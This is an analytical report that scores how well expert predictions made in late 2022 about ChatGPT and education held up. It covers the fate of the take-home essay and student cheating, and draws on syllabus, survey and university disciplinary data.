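# How well did 2022 expert predictions about generative AI in education hold up?

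## Which predictions are scored, and how

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days professors, university administrators, company executives and journalists were predicting what it would do to education. Evidence from the next three to four years bears on seven of their predictions: that take-home essays would disappear, that more students would cheat, that software or teachers could spot AI-written work, that schools would come to accept the chatbot as they had accepted the calculator, that universities would go back to supervised exams, that every student would get an AI tutor, and that students would stop thinking for themselves. Because hardly anyone worded a prediction in a way that evidence could settle, scoring them requires rules.

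### ChatGPT in December 2022

OpenAI built the chatbot from GPT-3.5, an upgraded version of its earlier text-generating model, GPT-3. According to the launch post (OpenAI, 2022), human trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate those conversations. Trainers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scores answers, and adjusted the chatbot until its answers scored well.

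OpenAI offered ChatGPT free as a "research preview". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "very much a research release" on Twitter, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and that it could claim not to know an answer but reply correctly when the question was slightly reworded. It also could not search the internet. People making forecasts that month had tried a fluent but unreliable program and had to guess how fast it would improve. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose (2022) was already reporting a rumour that a stronger model, GPT-4, would come out the following year.

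*ChatGPT gained 1 million users in under a week* (Mollman, 2022) reported OpenAI's count of more than a million sign-ups in five days. The investment bank UBS put the total at 57 million by the end of December, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). The software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog an account of a betting pool in which OpenAI employees guessed the number of users in the first week, with the highest guess being 100,000.

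Essays were the first worry because the autumn term was ending on many campuses and final papers were due. A second-year student in Pittsburgh told Mollenkamp (2022), in *Can Anti-Plagiarism Tools Detect When AI Chatbots Write Student Essays?*, that he found ChatGPT around finals week, used it on his own papers and sold about five more to other people. Huang (2023), in *Alarmed by A.I. Chatbots, Universities Start Revamping How They Teach*, reported that Antony Aumann, a philosopher at Northern Michigan University, was grading that December when he read the best paper in the class, whose author confessed that ChatGPT had written it. Huang also reported that take-home, open-book assignments had become a dominant form of assessment during the pandemic. This mattered as much as the timing, because it meant that students could paste a large part of the work due that month into a chatbot.

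Discussion on Twitter followed the same order. *Opportunities and Challenges of Integrating ChatGPT in Education* (2025) found a first surge of tweets when ChatGPT was released, mostly about its general use in school and students' assignments. A second came in January 2023, when ChatGPT passed law and business exams and New York City's schools blocked it.

### Who made predictions, and which ones count

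Some people set out their expectations in opinion essays, but many more gave a sentence or two in news stories. *ChatGPT in higher education* (Sullivan, Kelly and McLaughlan, 2023) analysed 100 news articles from Australia, New Zealand, the United States and Britain, nearly all about ChatGPT's first three months. Of these, 79 included comments from university staff, 30 from students, and 22 from ChatGPT or its maker. Administrators also posted their views directly. Bernard Bull, president of Concordia University Nebraska, tweeted that the technology "may well nudge us toward more deeply human approaches". Companies made claims about their own products. Eric Wang, a vice president at Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-checking software, told Mollenkamp that his company was "very confident" that the current generation of AI writing systems could be detected. Such forecasts also serve as advertising,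 which is a reason to check them with some care.

To be scored, a prediction needs a named speaker, a date, and a claim about what will happen. The first condition excludes the Pittsburgh student's forecast that "there's really no way to stop it", because he spoke under a false name. The third excludes advice, which often appears alongside forecasts. In Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT 'a powerful tool for education if used correctly'* (2022), Kate Devlin, who works on artificial intelligence at King's College London, expected ChatGPT to speed up changes to assessment that many universities had already begun. That forecast can be scored, but her call for universities not to return to formal timed exams is advice, which can't turn out true or false. In the same article, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School said that 70 per cent of his class were using ChatGPT two days after he introduced it,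 which is not scored because it had already happened.

The predictions scored here come mainly from December 2022. Statements from January to May 2023 are included where they complete a case, and are always dated because people who spoke later knew more. By late January, a professor might have marked many suspicious essays and read about the New York ban. Even then, the evidence was thin. On 24 January, Stock (2023) judged in *ChatGPT is changing education, AI experts say — but how?* that there was far too little data to support fears of students becoming dependent on the tool.

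This report scores authors on their text rather than their headlines, since editors usually write the headlines. *ChatGPT has arrived*, an essay by the psychologist Danny Oppenheimer (2023), ran under a headline that continued "and nothing has changed", but the summary line below it gave his view that ChatGPT may make cheating a little easier. Those are different predictions, and only the second is his. *The College Essay Is Dead* (Marche, 2022) has an even wider gap between headline and text, because the text gave academia ten years to face the new reality. Two weeks later Mollenkamp quoted Marche's headline and left out the ten years, which is probably how most people came to know the essay. A headline that became famous in its own right can be scored as a separate claim, but it does not count against the author.

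### From a vague sentence to a checkable claim

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed old forecasts and found that many were too vague to judge. A 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to score. A 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would come into use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to score despite its dates, because it is unclear how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Most of what people said about ChatGPT is similarly vague.

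Scoring a vague prediction requires restating it with a measure, a threshold and a date. In an invented example, a professor at an American university tells a reporter in December 2022, "Homework will never be the same."

1. Settle whom the sentence is about. Homework could mean a ten-year-old's spelling list or an MBA student's case study. Given the speaker and the topic of the interview, American undergraduate courses are the natural reading.
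2. Find a measure. "Never be the same" could become the share of instructors who have changed at least one graded homework task because of chatbots, which a survey can ask about.
3. Set a threshold. The sentence is sweeping, so a handful of instructors would not satisfy it. More than half is a fair minimum.
4. Set a date. The professor gave none, so the common date for all the predictions applies: the end of 2025.

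The checkable claim is that, by the end of 2025, more than half of instructors teaching US undergraduate courses will have changed at least one graded homework assignment because of chatbots.

The third step is the weakest, because whoever picks a threshold in 2026 already has a fair idea of how things turned out and can make a speaker look wise or foolish by changing it. The best protection is to hold speakers to their own wording, since "every student" sets a much higher threshold than "many students". Muehlhauser also points to an easier case, in which an imprecise forecast can still be judged because it is true on all reasonable readings or false on all of them.

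A precise claim can also be impossible to score because data are missing. Muehlhauser cites a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000. Researchers found figures for some years but not for 2000. Education has many such gaps. For instance, there is no register of cheating, so any claim about its extent has to rely on what students admit or what universities catch.

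### Direction, size and speed

Each prediction gets separate marks for direction, size and speed, because a single mark of right or wrong would leave out most of what we can learn from a forecast. The marks show whether things changed in the direction predicted, whether the change was as large as the speaker implied, and whether it happened as fast as they implied.

Suppose surveys found that 40 per cent of instructors had changed a homework task by the end of 2025, up from almost none, and that 55 per cent had by late 2026. The invented professor was right about the direction of change. The change was smaller than claimed at the end of 2025 but had passed the threshold by late 2026, so the main error was one of speed, and the professor should have allowed more time. If the figure had stayed at 40 per cent, the error would have been one of size, and the professor should have expected less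 change.

Direction is the easiest of the three marks to earn, so the verdicts give more weight to size and speed. Muehlhauser notes that anyone can collect correct forecasts by making easy ones, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. After a million people signed up for ChatGPT in five days, predicting that more students would use chatbots took little foresight.

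In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) also gave partial credit, grading 81 statements from old forecasts by degree of accuracy. Separate marks for direction, size and speed allow partial credit too, and they show which part of a prediction was wrong.

A statement is "too vague to score" if no outcome could contradict it. Roose ended his early December column with two such statements, writing that "maybe" ChatGPT was just a nifty tool for students, jokers and customer service departments, and then, "We are not ready." The programmer Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, reached the same verdict on most of Alvin Toffler's. The verdict does not mean that a prediction was wrong. A columnist thinking aloud does not have to make testable predictions, but if he doesn't, he cannot later take credit for having been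 right.

### Confidence, calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters who state probabilities can be held to a stricter test, calibration, which measures how closely their stated confidence matches results. Of all the things a person calls 70 per cent likely, about 70 per cent should happen. Calibration can only be judged over a long series of forecasts, because one failed prediction made at 70 per cent shows very little.

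The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. It is the squared gap between the stated probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better, with 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for complete certainty in the wrong direction.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
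| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who says 90 per cent and turns out wrong scores 0.81, more than twice the 0.36 of someone who said 60 per cent. Answering 50 per cent to every question gives no information and always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 has done worse than someone who answered that way.

Squaring the gap also gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe, so dramatic statements about education risk a worse score by exaggerating. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says so can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who says 90 per cent can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is no better than the score for saying 50 per cent, even though he leaned the right way.

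Almost none of the people who spoke about ChatGPT in those weeks gave a probability, so the Brier score is rarely usable. The OpenAI employees' bet had a measure and a deadline, unlike most of what experts said about schools, but it had no probabilities either. Muehlhauser is wary of adding numbers afterwards, such as 95 per cent for "will" and 50 for "may", because people use words like "likely" for hugely varying degrees of confidence. This report instead uses a cruder method, which combines the three marks with the firmness of the original wording. A flat "will" counts as a worse miss than a "may" if it fails, and earns more credit if it comes true.

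### Two scoring dates

The main scoring date is the end of 2025, three years after the release. By then, universities had had time to rewrite their rules and courses, and researchers had had time to run surveys and experiments. The second date, late 2026, helps to distinguish predictions that came true late from those that were wrong, and can reveal changes that had happened by 2025 but later reversed. Where a speaker named a longer period, both scores are provisional.

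What decides which date a piece of evidence belongs to is when people answered the questions, and publication can trail that by months. Surveys published in early 2026 often describe 2025, and they then count towards the first date. The lag was there from the start. The Stanford Daily's *Scores of Stanford students used ChatGPT on final exams, survey suggests* (2023) appeared on 22 January 2023 and reported a poll from earlier that month, in which about 17 per cent of respondents said they had used ChatGPT for assignments and exams in the autumn quarter. It is a 2023 source on behaviour in 2022. (It was also an informal poll on a social media app, and the newspaper warned that the count of 4,497 respondents might be inflated.)

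### Limits of the exercise

The predictions people still remember are not a fair sample of those made. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky worries about judging only forecasters who are famous for having been right. With ChatGPT, the bias may well favour predictions that were wrong, since alarmed predictions spread further than cautious ones. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) counted 53 uses of "cheat" and its variants in the education articles it drew from one Canadian newspaper, *The Globe and Mail*. To avoid selecting forecasters by their fame for being right, Luu started from a list of futurists that someone else had compiled. No comparable list exists for the first weeks of ChatGPT, so a tally of hits and misses among seven well-known predictions is weak evidence of how well experts predicted in general.

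Most of the evidence is also American, British or Australian. Sullivan and colleagues covered four English-speaking countries. Sun, Unlu and Johri examined 198 news articles, all from American media, for *Sociotechnical Imaginaries of ChatGPT in Higher Education*. An exception is Stock, who interviewed experts in Germany, Britain, India and Canada for a German broadcaster. A prediction that failed in the United States may therefore have come true in India with little record of it in these sources.

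The hardest problem is that predictions can change what they predict. By January 2023, some Stanford professors had overhauled their courses in anticipation of what students might do with ChatGPT. If enough teachers respond to a forecast of mass cheating by moving work into the classroom, cheating may stay low and the forecast will look wrong, even though it correctly described what would have happened otherwise. Warnings about cheating can also encourage it. Sullivan and colleagues warned that students who keep reading about others cheating with ChatGPT may become more likely to do it themselves. We can't observe what would have happened without the predictions and news coverage, so the scores don't measure how much the predictions caused or prevented.

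## "The college essay is dead": did take-home writing disappear?

Four of the boldest forecasts about student writing appeared within ten days of ChatGPT's release. Kevin Bryan, an associate professor at the University of Toronto, tweeted, "You can no longer give take-home exams/homework". He thought the chatbot did better than the average MBA even on questions that combined several fields of knowledge. Marche, a novelist who used to teach Shakespeare at university, quoted the tweet in "The College Essay Is Dead", published in The Atlantic on 6 December. In the article itself, he wrote that the tradition of teaching through essays was "about to be disrupted from the ground up". Humanities departments grade undergraduates on essays and award doctorates on dissertations, and he asked what would happen once software could do much of the writing for both.

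Marche's main example predated ChatGPT. Mike Sharples, a professor in Britain, had used GPT-3 to write an essay on learning styles that he considered graduate-level. Marche leaned towards giving its opening paragraph a B+, and said that it read like filler but that most student essays did too.

Daniel Herman, who taught English at a high school in Berkeley, went further three days later. He wrote in *The End of High School English* (Herman, 2022), also in The Atlantic, that ChatGPT "may signal the end of writing assignments altogether". He judged its prose better than most of what an average teacher or professor sees. Some teachers were already planning to have students write by hand or in class. Herman called this shortsighted because he doubted that the exercise was still worth doing. On the same day, Nature published *AI bot ChatGPT writes smart essays* (Stokel-Walker, 2022), in which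 the legal scholar Lilian Edwards said that, at the moment, it was looking "a lot like the end of essays as an assignment for education".

Some of these statements were firmer than others. Bryan made a flat claim in the present tense. Edwards described only how things looked at the moment, Herman wrote "may", and Marche gave academia ten years to face the change.

### The dissenters

Some people who taught or studied writing thought these claims were overblown. Daniel Lametti wrote in Slate on 7 December that the college essay "isn't doomed". *Disagreement about AI and education* (O'Toole, 2022), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quoted this line alongside Marche's. A writing teacher in Inside Higher Ed called the titles of Marche's and Herman's articles hyperbolic and pointed out that neither article was really about the death of anything. The teacher gave ChatGPT an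 admissions essay prompt and found the result technically proficient but lifeless, though the teacher conceded that it was probably passable for many students.

Steven Krause gave the most detailed reply in *AI Can Save Writing by Killing "The College Essay"*, after his students had just spent about a month experimenting with GPT-3 in his digital writing course. He called the idea that the essay assignment had become irrelevant "nonsense", but added that it might not be nonsense for long. Some of his reasons were technical. No prompt had given him or his students more than about two paragraphs of useful text, so they had to stitch pieces together and write the transitions themselves. The software also invented its sources. When he twice asked ChatGPT for a 1,000-word essay on insanity in *Hamlet*, both answers were much too short and read as if a robot had written them. He thought a cheating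 student would do better to search Google for an existing paper.

Krause's other reason was that ChatGPT threatened essays that teachers assign far more than essays they teach. A teacher who assigns an essay sets a topic and a length and collects the result, while one who teaches it also looks at plans and drafts, has classmates comment and asks for revisions. His technical objections soon stopped applying, as he half expected, because later chatbots could search the web and write at length. The distinction between assigning and teaching has held up better, and it comes up again in the arguments of 2025 and 2026.

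### Two claims in one slogan

"The essay is dead" can mean that a take-home essay no longer gives a teacher good evidence of what a student can do, or that teachers stop assigning essays. These claims need separate scores because a test can stay in use for years after it loses its value. In December 2022, people treated the two claims as one, perhaps because they assumed that teachers would soon drop a test that had stopped working.

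The claim about evidence can be taken to mean that, by the end of 2025, a student who knew little about a subject could use a chatbot to produce a passing answer to an ordinary essay question. The natural measure for the claim about practice is how much essay writing teachers still set and how much it counts towards grades. "Dead" and "altogether" imply a fall to almost nothing, so a threshold of a fall of half by the end of 2025 would be generous to the prediction.

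### Is a take-home essay still good evidence?

In an early test, physicists at Durham University had an OpenAI text model write a series of submissions for an essay assignment in a real module, Physics in Society, and then marked them. The title of their paper, *The death of the short-form physics essay in the coming AI revolution*, strongly suggests they concluded that AI would end this kind of assignment.

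In the summer of 2023, the political scientist Corey Robin informally tested ChatGPT on his essay questions. Its first answers lacked a clear thesis, referred to texts the class had not read, and made basic errors about the texts it had. He could give such papers a C or lower without having to prove who wrote them. Then his daughter refined the prompts, and the essays became more specific and answered the question. In *How ChatGPT changed my plans for the fall*, Robin (2023) concluded that a student with a minimal sense of what a paper should look like could easily get excellent work out of the program. This answers Krause's point about the effort of prompting, since little effort was needed.

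By 2025 even that much skill was unnecessary. In the University of Manchester's *An Essay in Seconds* (2025), a learning technologist with no background in the subject described producing what looked like a very respectable undergraduate essay in under thirty minutes, with no special prompting. That was the technologist's own judgment, as nobody marked the essay blind. That summer, Times Higher Education's *Have chatbots killed the student essay?* (2025) reported that many academics had come out of the marking season convinced that submitted writing no longer reliably showed what students had learned.

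All of this evidence comes from demonstrations and testimony. A stronger test would compare the same students' marks on take-home essays with their marks under supervision, before and after 2022. Still, the evidence is consistent, and even defenders of the essay accept much of the case against it. In *Should we kill the essay?*, Zaphir (2025) wrote that ChatGPT could perform every technical writing skill in seconds and for free, but also suggested ways to strengthen the essay as an assessment.

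Some of the problems with take-home essays predate chatbots. Students could always buy or copy an essay, and Marche mentioned a student in New Zealand who had confessed in May 2022 to writing papers with AI. Francis, Smith and colleagues argued in *Generative AI exposes longstanding flaws in the use of essay assessments* (April 2026) that universities had adopted the essay as the "gold standard" of coursework while misunderstanding its purpose, which was to make thinking visible. A finished text handed in at the end of term shows little of that thinking, and less than Krause's taught essay does.

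"The essay is dead" holds up well as a claim about evidence. It was right about the direction of change. It was also right about the size of the change for ordinary take-home questions, but not for courses in which the teacher follows the work from plan to final draft. The claim was slightly early in December 2022, since Robin's first batch of ChatGPT essays would have earned poor marks even in mid-2023.

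### How much do essays still count?

The best evidence on practice comes from course syllabi, in which American instructors set out what students must do and how much each part counts. Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, assembled about 1.1 million of them for *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). They cover some 400,000 courses and in places go back to 2005. The syllabi come from universities that publish near-complete archives, and in 2022–23 they covered about half of the undergraduate course sections at those universities and 65 per cent of enrolment.

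An OpenAI model read each syllabus, listed the parts of the grade with their weights, and copied the line of text each came from. Light then sorted the parts by their labels into exams, homework, participation, projects, presentations, labs, essays and other work. A person checked 250 syllabi and found that the model had extracted the whole grading scheme correctly in 85 per cent of them. Most errors were either missing grades or subtotals counted as separate items. Light saw no sign that the errors clustered in particular fields, years or kinds of work, so they should make his estimates noisier without biasing them.

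He compared each course only with itself over time, using autumn 2022, the last term before ChatGPT could have influenced course plans, as the baseline. Humanities enrolment had been falling for years, and in a simple average over all courses that decline could have looked like a shift away from essays.

By autumn 2025 the weight of essays had fallen by 11 per cent relative to the baseline, while participation and presentations had gained 7 per cent. The decline was gradual, with no sudden drop after ChatGPT. Essays had originally carried 13 per cent of the average grade, so they lost only about 1.4 percentage points and still carried between 11 and 12 per cent.

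| Share of grade, 2022–23 | Essays | Homework | Exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| All courses | 13.0% | 16.0% | 34.1% |
| Humanities | 19.5% | 12.8% | 20.9% |
| Social science | 18.5% | 13.3% | 29.9% |
| Business | 7.6% | 16.7% | 46.9% |
| Computer science | 3.8% | 22.2% | 42.6% |

The baseline figures from Light also put Marche's premise in perspective. He wrote that humanities departments judge their undergraduates on their essays, but at these universities essays made up less than a fifth of the average humanities grade even before ChatGPT. (Sorting by label may miss some written work that instructors called a project or something else.)

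Other parts of the syllabus changed much faster. Before autumn 2022, fewer than 1 per cent of syllabi mentioned AI tools, and most of those covered things like translation software in language classes. By autumn 2025, more than half had an AI policy, usually a restrictive one. An instructor can add a paragraph of rules in a few minutes, but replacing an essay means designing a new assessment and finding time to run it.

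Instructors also cut back on unsupervised exams. These had become more common during the pandemic, and between 5 and 15 per cent of courses still had one in 2022–23. The share fell after ChatGPT's release, but Light warns that it might have fallen anyway as pandemic habits faded. He also gives conflicting accounts of the size of the drop. In one place he puts the share below its pre-pandemic level by 2024–25, but in the conclusion he says unsupervised exams were still more common in 2025–26 than in the year before the pandemic.

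### The comparison with COVID

The pandemic is a useful comparison because it also made students' work hard to verify. In spring 2020, instructors moved about 2.1 percentage points of the average grade away from exams and added 1.8 points to homework. This shift took a single semester and lasted for years. Light calls the response to ChatGPT an order of magnitude smaller and slower.

His own figures support "slower" better than "smaller". The essay lost 1.4 points, about two-thirds of what exams lost in 2020. But the essay's decline took six semesters, averaging less than a quarter of a point each, so it was roughly nine times slower. The true gap in size is probably wider, because most of the universities are in Texas, where campuses were teaching in person again by autumn 2021, and the pandemic probably changed courses more elsewhere.

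The study is also limited by its sample, which is skewed towards Texas, where state law requires universities to post their syllabi. Of the 25 institutions Light lists, 14 are in Texas and four more are campuses of Arizona State University. Most of the 25 are large and public. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the number of institutions as 25 in some places and 20 in another, and the syllabus counts in its own list add up to about 634,000, not 1.1 million. None of these problems gives a reason to suspect that the fall in essay weight was many times larger than the study found.

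A more important limitation for the question of take-home writing is that Light sorted work by its label, so an essay that students write in class under supervision still counts as an essay. If many instructors moved their essays into the classroom without changing their grade weights, take-home essays declined by more than 11 per cent.

### Pages assigned

A second measure comes from the National Survey of Student Engagement (NSSE), which asks students at several hundred colleges, nearly all in the United States, how many papers of various lengths their instructors have assigned during the school year. NSSE's *Amount of Writing* explains that the survey's staff estimate the total number of pages assigned by multiplying the number of papers in each length band by a typical page count.

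In NSSE's comparison data, first-year students reported an average of 53.4 pages of assigned writing in the 2021 and 2022 surveys combined (NSSE, 2022) and 59.9 in the 2024 and 2025 surveys combined (NSSE, 2025). The number of short papers hardly changed, and papers of six pages or more became slightly more common. In the later surveys, 92 per cent of first-years had to write at least one paper of up to five pages.

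Different colleges take part in different years, which could account for some of the rise. But the University of Nebraska at Kearney took part in both 2022 and 2025, and the page count reported by its first-years rose from 43.3 to 48.2. Its samples were small, about 300 students and then 180. The earlier surveys also cover part of the pandemic, which may have lowered the starting figure. The survey question doesn't separate writing done at home from writing done in class.

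The two measures are compatible, because an instructor can assign the same three papers as before and give them slightly less weight. On these measures, the claim that essays disappeared by the end of 2025 is false whether "disappeared" means falling to zero or falling by half.

Essays and homework together made up 29 per cent of the average grade in 2022–23, and Light found only marginal changes in grading over the next three years. Judged by grades, the headline was right about the direction of change but greatly overstated its size. Edwards's remark about essays as an assignment made the same mistake, but less severely, because she hedged it. Bryan's tweet is best read as a judgement that take-home work had become pointless. He had a strong case for that, but the tweet was wrong as a description of what instructors could or would do.

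### High-school English

Herman's forecast was about schools, where the evidence consists of individual teachers' accounts, including his own. He revised the forecast within nine months. In *ChatGPT Could Spur the Rebirth of High-School English* (2023), he recalled predicting the end of high-school English and wrote that "we might already be witnessing its rebirth". He had not changed his mind about the formal essay, to which he said "Goodbye and good riddance". He stopped assigning an eight-to-ten-page paper on *Moby-Dick*. Students would instead respond to prompts in a notebook during class and, after a couple of weeks, turn some of that writing into a piece to hand in.

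So writing assignments did not end even in Herman's own classroom. He adopted a version of the in-class writing that he had called shortsighted in December. He also acknowledged that his independent school gave him unusual freedom, and that standards and mandates would prevent other teachers from making such changes. He said he could not promise that his students wouldn't meet college professors "still assigning the academic essay as if nothing has changed". For students who started college over the next two years, this caveat was more accurate than the prediction he became known for.

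Other English teachers reacted similarly. Berman (2022), who had taught for 25 years, asked in the headline of *ChatGPT may doom high school English classes like mine* whether that was such a bad thing. Almost two years after ChatGPT's release, a teacher writing in Education Week (2024) asked whether they were now condemned to go through the motions, and decided to change the purpose of the class instead of giving up on writing. Three teachers who write for the press can't show us what happened in thousands of schools. Still, Herman's "altogether" set a very high bar, and he hedged with "may", so his prediction was a mild miss.

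### Marche's ten years

Marche based his timetable on his experience as a professor. He allowed two years for students to figure out the technology, three more for professors to recognise that students were using it, and another five for administrators to decide "what, if anything, to do about it". Counted from the article's publication in December 2022, those periods end in December of 2024, 2027 and 2032.

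Students took only weeks to figure out ChatGPT. By 22 December 2022, many of Berman's pupils had admitted to using it for history notes, complex maths problems and the analysis of French poetry, and the Stanford poll of January 2023 suggested that undergraduates were using it too. Some of these students may only have been trying the tool, but by July 2023 Robin's daughter had worked out how to get good essays from it, about a year and a half ahead of Marche's schedule. Marche had partly anticipated this, writing elsewhere in the article that finding a text generator still took a little initiative, "but not for long".

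Professors were almost as quick. Aumann had caught a student in December 2022, and the historian Bret Devereaux reported in ACOUP's *Collections* in February 2023 that he had already received assignments written by ChatGPT. Around the same time, The Chronicle of Higher Education described the chatbot as "now pervasive". By the end of that academic year, Ian Bogost had talked with dozens of educators and students for *The First Year of AI College Ends in Ruin*, and found accusations and confusion over papers that software had flagged as AI-written. People who write about ChatGPT are more alert to it than most, so the syllabi are a better guide to the whole profession. More than half of them had an AI policy by autumn 2025, over two years before Marche's date, and many instructors surely knew about ChatGPT before they wrote a policy.

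The last stage of Marche's prediction can't be judged until 2032, but so far it looks like his best guess. In April 2026, Francis and colleagues were still arguing with other academics who believed that a centuries-old form of assessment would survive generative AI. Light's grade weights had barely changed, although they record instructors' choices and Marche's prediction was about administrators.

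Marche expected awareness to spread far more slowly than it did, but his timeline for institutional change has been roughly right so far. This counts against his reasoning, because he attributed half of the ten years to people not yet understanding or noticing what was going on. They noticed within months, and grading still changed slowly. Light suggests three causes. Designing new assessments takes a lot of resources, and instructors don't know whether AI will become a normal professional tool, in which case restricting it could prove a mistake. Above all, nothing forces them to act. In spring 2020, with buildings closed, they could not hold in-person exams, but they can keep setting and marking essays indefinitely, even if they learn less from them than they used to.

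## Did ChatGPT make students cheat more?

Teachers kept setting and marking essays after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so students had plenty of chances to have a chatbot do graded work, and many commentators expected them to do so. Soon after the release, Jack Goodman, founder of the study-help company Studiosity, warned in *Responding to robot writing in universities* that software like ChatGPT could make cheating "run-of-the-mill, free, and potentially acceptable" for millions of students. He compared it with essay mills, websites that usually charged a few hundred dollars to write a student's essay and took between a day and two weeks.

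The astrophysicist Peter Coles made a firmer prediction in his blog post *Essays, Mills and ChatGPT* (telescoper, 2023). He wrote on 13 January 2023 that something like ChatGPT would soon put essay mills out of business, because it would be far cheaper and many more people would use it. He knew of a pilot programme in which the chatbot had averaged about 70 per cent on short student essays.

Thomas Lancaster, a computer scientist at Imperial College London who studies cheating, was calmer. He told Stokel-Walker, in the Nature article of 9 December 2022, that ChatGPT added little to what students could already buy from essay mills. He had a point, even in Britain, where Parliament had outlawed the trade that April. According to a post on the British Educational Research Association's blog, the law bans selling and advertising essays in the UK but not buying them, and many of the biggest sellers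 are American and out of its reach.

Lancaster, Goodman and Coles all reasoned from essay mills but came to different conclusions. Lancaster compared what students could get, while Goodman and Coles compared what it would cost them. Who was right depends largely on why most students had never bought an essay. If the price and the wait had put them off, free, instant essays should lead to a surge in cheating. If they thought cheating was wrong or feared the consequences, a lower price would matter much less.

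### What "more cheating" can mean

"More cheating" can mean that a larger share of students cheat, that universities prove more cases, or that students hand in more work they did not do. These measures can move in different directions. In an invented example, 65 of the 100 students in a year group each copy one assignment from a friend, and the university proves two cases. The next year, the same 65 each have a chatbot write five assignments, and the university proves one case. The share of students who cheat is unchanged and the number of proven cases has halved, but students have handed in five times as much work they did not do.

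Testing the forecast of a surge therefore requires three thresholds, all for the end of 2025. A doubling is a fair reading of "surge" for proven cases and for the amount of work. The share of students who cheat can't double, because it was already well above half in surveys of American high schools before ChatGPT, so a rise of ten percentage points is a more sensible test for that measure.

### The share of students who cheat

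The best-known evidence against a surge in cheating came from Stanford University. Denise Pope, a senior lecturer in education there, co-founded Challenge Success, a nonprofit that has surveyed high schools for more than 15 years. Its anonymous surveys ask students about particular acts in the past month, such as copying material word for word for an assignment or knowingly looking at someone else's answer during a test. Pope told Spector (2023), in *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?*, that for years before ChatGPT some 60 to 70 per cent of students had admitted to at least one such act. In the 2023 surveys the share stayed about the same or fell slightly.

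Pope, her Stanford colleague Victor Lee, Sarah Miles and others published a fuller analysis in *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024). They used three high schools where students had answered the cheating questions both before and after November 2022, so differences between schools could not distort the comparison. Cheating stayed relatively stable overall, although the changes varied by type. Most students thought schools should not allow a chatbot to write an entire paper, but many supported using one to get started or to explain a new idea.

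Three schools are a small sample for conclusions about a country. The answers are also self-reports, though Pope thought anonymous students were surprisingly honest and, if anything, understated how often they cheated. A bigger problem for judging the forecast is that the total counts students who cheated at least once, however often or by whatever method. A student who glanced at a neighbour's test once counts the same as one who handed in ten chatbot essays, and a student who switched from copying friends to using ChatGPT does not change the total. Because around two-thirds of students already count as having cheated, most of any increase in cheating would come from them and would not show up in the total.

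The data were also collected early, when a flat result was likely whether or not chatbots lead students to cheat. Lee told Spector in October 2023 that the data suggested AI was not increasing the frequency of cheating, but that this might change as students got to know the technology. That caveat deserved more attention. Spector's article opened with the researchers' view that teachers' concern was misdirected, and press coverage that winter treated the findings as proof that the fears had been overblown. A national survey by the Pew Research Center that autumn found that only 13 per cent of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. Even if all of them had used it to cheat, and about two-thirds of them were already cheating in other ways, ChatGPT would have raised the share of students who cheat by only four or five percentage points, which would be hard to see in data from three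 schools.

McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Pew in September and October 2025. Fifty-nine per cent said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, including about a third who said it happened extremely or very often. Only 14 per cent said it happened rarely or never. Among teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork themselves, 76 per cent said such cheating happened at least somewhat often. They may know more about it, or they may assume that others do as they do. All these answers are impressions of other students' behaviour, and a few well-known cases can make a whole school think that everyone is cheating.

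The forecast of a surge in the share of students who cheat was wrong for the first year. Whether it was also wrong by the end of 2025 is still unclear, because the teenagers Pew surveyed were describing their classmates, and the Stanford researchers had not yet reported that year's answers from the same schools. The share could have risen by ten points since 2023.

### The cases universities proved

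British universities have to answer freedom of information requests, so their disciplinary figures are easier to obtain than most. For *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024), the magazine Times Higher Education asked all 24 members of the Russell Group, an association of large research universities, how many AI-related cases they had recorded, and some reported striking numbers.

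| University | Suspected, 2022–23 | Penalties, 2022–23 | Suspected, 2023–24 | Penalties, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | 6 | 6 | 92 | 79 |
| Queen Mary, London | 10 | 9 | 89 | 89 |
| Glasgow | 36 | 26 | 130 | 78, with more pending |
| London School of Economics | fewer than 5 | not given | 20 | not yet available |
| Queen's, Belfast | 0 | not given | 0 | not given |

Penalties at Sheffield, Queen Mary and Glasgow rose from a combined 41 to 246 in a year. The increase continued at the London School of Economics, which had 40 students under investigation in 2024–25, according to Roar News, the student newspaper of King's College London. King's investigated 32 students that year, disciplined 17 and expelled five.

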